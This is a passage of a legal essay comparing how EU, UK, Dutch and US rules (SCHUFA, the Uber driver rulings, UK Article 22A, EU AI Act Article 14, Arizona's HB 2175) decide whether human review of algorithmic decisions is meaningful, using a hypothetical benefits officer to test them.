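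SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells businesses a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. After a lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

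The CJEU rejected that defence, which relies on a bank's formal power to ignore a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody could give OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied, and the German court had serious doubts about the German law that was supposed to authorise it.

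The judges relied on how often a low score led to a refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding makes the score a decision. If banks had lent to a third of the people with low scores, the case might have gone the other way. The judges didn't look at any bank employee's work, and they had no evidence of how long she spent on an application, what her screen showed or whether her manager punished her for disagreeing with the score.

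A bank can't easily fake that kind of evidence, but like any approval rate, it doesn't show whether the staff read the files. This objection doesn't undermine the judgment, because the court was deciding who owes the applicant an explanation, which she needs however careful the bank is. It wasn't accusing anyone of rubber-stamping. The court did not define "strongly", and its reasoning fits less well where one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision.

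### Two reviewers in Kraków

In the Netherlands, a case brought by a group of Uber drivers required the courts to examine the human reviewers. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts because it suspected them of fraud. It said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that closing an account required a unanimous decision by two employees on a specialist risk team. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the software applied dozens of rules, and Uber's protocols required the employees to consider other facts as well.

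On paper, Uber's process is far better than the one in Anna's office, because either employee could stop a closure. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted the two employees' decision as human intervention (WageIndicator's *March 2021*), based on Uber's own explanation (De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*).

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side, reports that the judges found the reviews not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes what was missing. Uber had not heard the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided what to do. The reviewers worked remotely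 from Kraków, and Uber had not made their qualifications clear, according to the AI Incident Database. (The WageIndicator summary ends by reporting the opposite result, that people were meaningfully involved, but this contradicts its own account of the reasoning and the other reports.)

The first court accepted a description of the procedure, while the second wanted proof that the employees had investigated. The requirement that both employees agree didn't help Uber. Two people who look only at the same fraud alert will probably agree, so their agreement is weak evidence about the driver.

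A test based on proof favours organisations that keep good records. A careful team without records would fail, which isn't very unfair, since Uber could have kept records and the drivers couldn't see what happened in Kraków. The greater danger is that a careless team with extensive records could pass. An employer could add a box marked "I have considered all relevant facts" to the approval screen, and a court would need other evidence to find out whether the reviewers had considered them.

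The drivers sued for information, and three of the four won on that point, according to BDK Advokati. The court also rejected Uber's argument that it could keep secret how its fraud detection worked. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a later ruling that Uber had failed to comply, which brought a penalty of €584,000.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other decisions, made between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that 171 French drivers had complained. Uber's system had temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The legal question was easier because the Dutch authority found a "complete absence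 of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority therefore didn't have to decide how much intervention would have been enough. Uber has appealed. It told the Associated Press, in *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of driver accounts* (2026), that it had dropped these policies years ago and that its safeguards include human reviews.

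### The job applicants in the red pile

The United Kingdom has put the missing standard into its legislation. In 2025, Parliament added Article 22A to the UK's version of the GDPR, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had already read the old Article 22 in much the same way.

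The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the regulator's findings on recruitment, says a person is meaningfully involved if they can really influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who simply applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

Most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought they met this standard. Their software scored how well each applicant fitted the job, and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. In its case study, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green, and the manager has been trained to review all of them. He concentrates on the greens,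 may read some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated decisions.

This manager is much better placed than Anna. He can open every applicant's answers, his training tells him to, and nothing in the example suggests that anyone would punish him for it. He may well have a practical option to refuse, at least for any one applicant, but the red rejections still fail the test because he doesn't use that option. The regulator's approach is therefore closest to the view that a rushed approval is not a decision. It applies to each applicant separately, so the manager may decide one application and the software another on the same morning.

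The ICO also rejects an argument that an employer might take from the process view, that managers and psychologists are involved in a decision because they often help to set up the scoring. The regulator doesn't count this work because it happens long before anyone applies. That seems right for recruitment, because a psychologist who sets the weight for "resourcefulness" has never studied the case in question, unlike the staff who plan an air strike.

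British employers may let software decide alone if they apply the safeguards for automated decisions, whereas EU organisations first need one of the three exceptions. Many British employers apparently do. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff, by a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Employers that apply the safeguards are at least open about automating the decision, and rejected applicants know what to challenge.

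The regulator, the ICO, gives more detail about evidence in *Human review*, its guidance for organisations that use AI. It expects reviewers to have suitable qualifications and training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. It also expects organisations to log every override, with reasons. It suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies misleading information to find out whether reviewers' input is meaningful, much like planting errors in a queue.

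The log could discourage overrides if only overrides need a written reason, as on Anna's screen. Under the same guidance, organisations should also record the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions, which is the better rule provided it covers approvals too.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 and Article 22A apply to decisions about people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the design of the software. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess job applicants, borrowers and people claiming public benefits.

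Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build some of the necessary measures into the product and identify others for the customer to put in place. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
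- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Under Article 26 of the Act, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separate checks make this stricter than Uber's rule that two employees had to agree.

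The law is unusual in naming automation bias, but its rule is weak because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. Warning participants that the machine could be wrong helped them little in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment. A stronger rule would make the organisation measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch, which is closer to what Green proposes.

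Article 14 also can't settle disputes yet, because the duties for high-risk AI haven't started. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Twelve assumptions that fail in practice

A system could meet every item in Article 14 and still have a reviewer who approves everything. The EDPS explained why in its 2025 paper, which discusses twelve assumptions organisations make about human oversight, with an example of each going wrong.

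| The assumption | The example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Its output won't affect the person's judgement | Radiologists did worse when the software suggested a wrong score |
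| A decision isn't automated if someone supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| The supervisor has authority | Ofqual's advisory group could not change how it used the grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down |
| The supervisor has the means to override | Polish job-centre advisers had too much work and too little guidance |
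| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice misled clinicians |
| Oversight makes up for a flawed system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM's cancer-treatment software |
| The supervisor knows what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a domestic-violence score |
| The supervisor is able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian |
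| The supervisor has the right intentions | Australian welfare staff had targets for the number of debt notices |

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a legal test can miss inadequate human review if it looks only at the reviewers' authority and competence. Between 2016 and 2019 the government compared people's tax records with the income they had declared when claiming benefits, and often sent debt notices to those whose figures didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS says that in theory they had the power and understanding to override the system, but that many processed notices without proper review because their targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

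The examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The EDPS also states that the paper isn't a legal interpretation, so no court has to follow it. The paper's most useful suggestion for lawyers is that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were operating on its own and provide effective oversight accordingly. In court, a presumption like this would put the burden of proof on the organisation that claims its review is real, as the Amsterdam judges did.

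### Laws that tell a doctor to judge

Some American states regulate health insurance more directly by prescribing who must make the decision. Under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, a medical director must review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement before a health plan rejects a claim or a request for advance approval of treatment as not medically necessary. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, according to Knight in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article from the health-care vendor CureIS Healthcare.

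California has had a similar law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, since January 2025. Only a licensed clinician competent to assess the patient's condition may make such decisions, and the clinician must consider the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. This requirement rules out a review like Anna's, in which the person deciding never sees that evidence.

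Both laws allow insurers to use software. Arizona requires a doctor's review only for denials, so claims that the software approves don't need one. This makes it easier for an insurer to pay a claim than to deny it, which is sensible because a wrong payment costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial may leave a patient without treatment.

The duty to review each denial individually directly addresses the signing of denials in bulk, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. It is less effective against a target like the one alleged at naviHealth, which could influence even a medical director who reads every file. A patient could argue that judgement under such pressure isn't independent, but would first have to find out about the target.

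Knight describes a related problem of proof, in which most insurers can show that somebody looked at a denial, but far fewer can show exactly what data, rules and recommendation that person had at the time. CureIS has a commercial interest in this claim, though the point also follows from the Uber case. A name and a timestamp prove that somebody clicked, but a court also has to know what the person could see to determine whether she exercised judgment.

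### One officer with 200 files a day

Suppose Ruth works for a public agency that pays disability benefits. An outside company sends the agency a fraud score for each claimant, and Ruth's screen shows it as a recommendation to pay or stop payment. She gets 200 files a day, 160 marked "Pay" and 40 marked "Stop".

If she divided a seven-hour day equally, she would have about two minutes for each file. Instead she spends 30 seconds on each "Pay", which takes 80 minutes in all and leaves eight and a half minutes for each "Stop". That is usually enough to read the claimant's letters, which she can open. She is well trained and free to disagree, and on average she rejects one "Stop" in forty. (The 160 payments cause less concern, though a claimant whom the software underpays would see it differently.)

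One Friday she falls behind. She reads the first thirty "Stop" files properly and approves the last ten after a glance at the score. The table applies each test to the two groups of files, as if Arizona's rule covered benefits as well as health insurance.

| Test | The thirty files she read | The ten she glanced at |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | The score is probably an automated decision | The same |
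| Amsterdam appeal ruling | Depends on what the agency can prove | The same, and harder to prove |
| UK Article 22A | Meaningful human involvement | Solely automated |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Met if the system allows effective oversight | The same |
| Arizona's rule | Met | Broken |

The British and Arizona tests depend on what Ruth does with each file. The SCHUFA test depends on how often a bad score leads to a stopped payment, which is 39 times in 40, so her careful work on the first thirty files doesn't affect the result. Article 14 is about what the system allows her to do, which was the same on Friday afternoon as before.

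For the first thirty claimants, the seemingly opposite answers from SCHUFA and Article 22A can both be right. The company made an automated decision when it produced the score, and Ruth made a human one when she read the file. The company would then have to explain the score to the claimants, and the agency would have to give them a real review. The ten claimants from Friday afternoon have a stronger complaint, and the British test identifies it best.

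It is also the hardest complaint to prove, because the agency's log shows Ruth's name next to all forty decisions. Approval times would help distinguish ten approvals in two minutes from eight minutes spent on each file, but only if the agency records them and the claimant can obtain them. A regulator could combine the tests by using agreement rates to choose which offices to examine, then checking how long their staff spend on each file, what they can see and how many planted errors they catch.

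Ruth's manager could not tell from any of the tests whether 200 files is too many. If all 200 were marked "Stop", Ruth would have two minutes for each. The ICO refers to a "manageable caseload" but leaves others to decide whether that is enough time.

### Whether the tests protect an officer who refuses

Suppose Ruth starts to distrust the fraud score and each day rejects twelve of the forty "Stop" recommendations, with a sound reason each time. After a month, her manager gives her a formal warning for low productivity.

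The claimants could use the warning as strong evidence that nobody at the agency is really free to disagree with the software. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent, and the EDPS says that operators can exercise agency only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system.

It is less clear that any of this helps Ruth. Article 22 gives rights to the person affected by the decision. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act impose duties on providers and deployers. The deployer must give its overseers authority and support, but the articles don't cover what happens to an overseer whose manager punishes her for using that authority. Employment law, her contract or public service rules may protect her, depending on the country.

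The AI Act also extends the EU's protection of whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. This could help Ruth if she reported that the agency punishes officers for overriding its software. Rejecting twelve files a day probably doesn't count as a report, so an officer who does her job well but reports nothing may have less protection under the Act than one who complains to a regulator.

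Lawmakers could close this gap by barring employers from penalising a reviewer for an override if she recorded an honest reason based on the file. Managers could still deal with careless overrides by having a colleague check samples of overrides and approvals.

A medical director in Arizona already has a somewhat better argument than Ruth. The statute requires her to exercise independent judgement before a denial, so an insurer that disciplines her for rejecting the software's recommendations is arguably punishing her for obeying the law. She would still have to persuade a court that the statute protects her as well as her patients.
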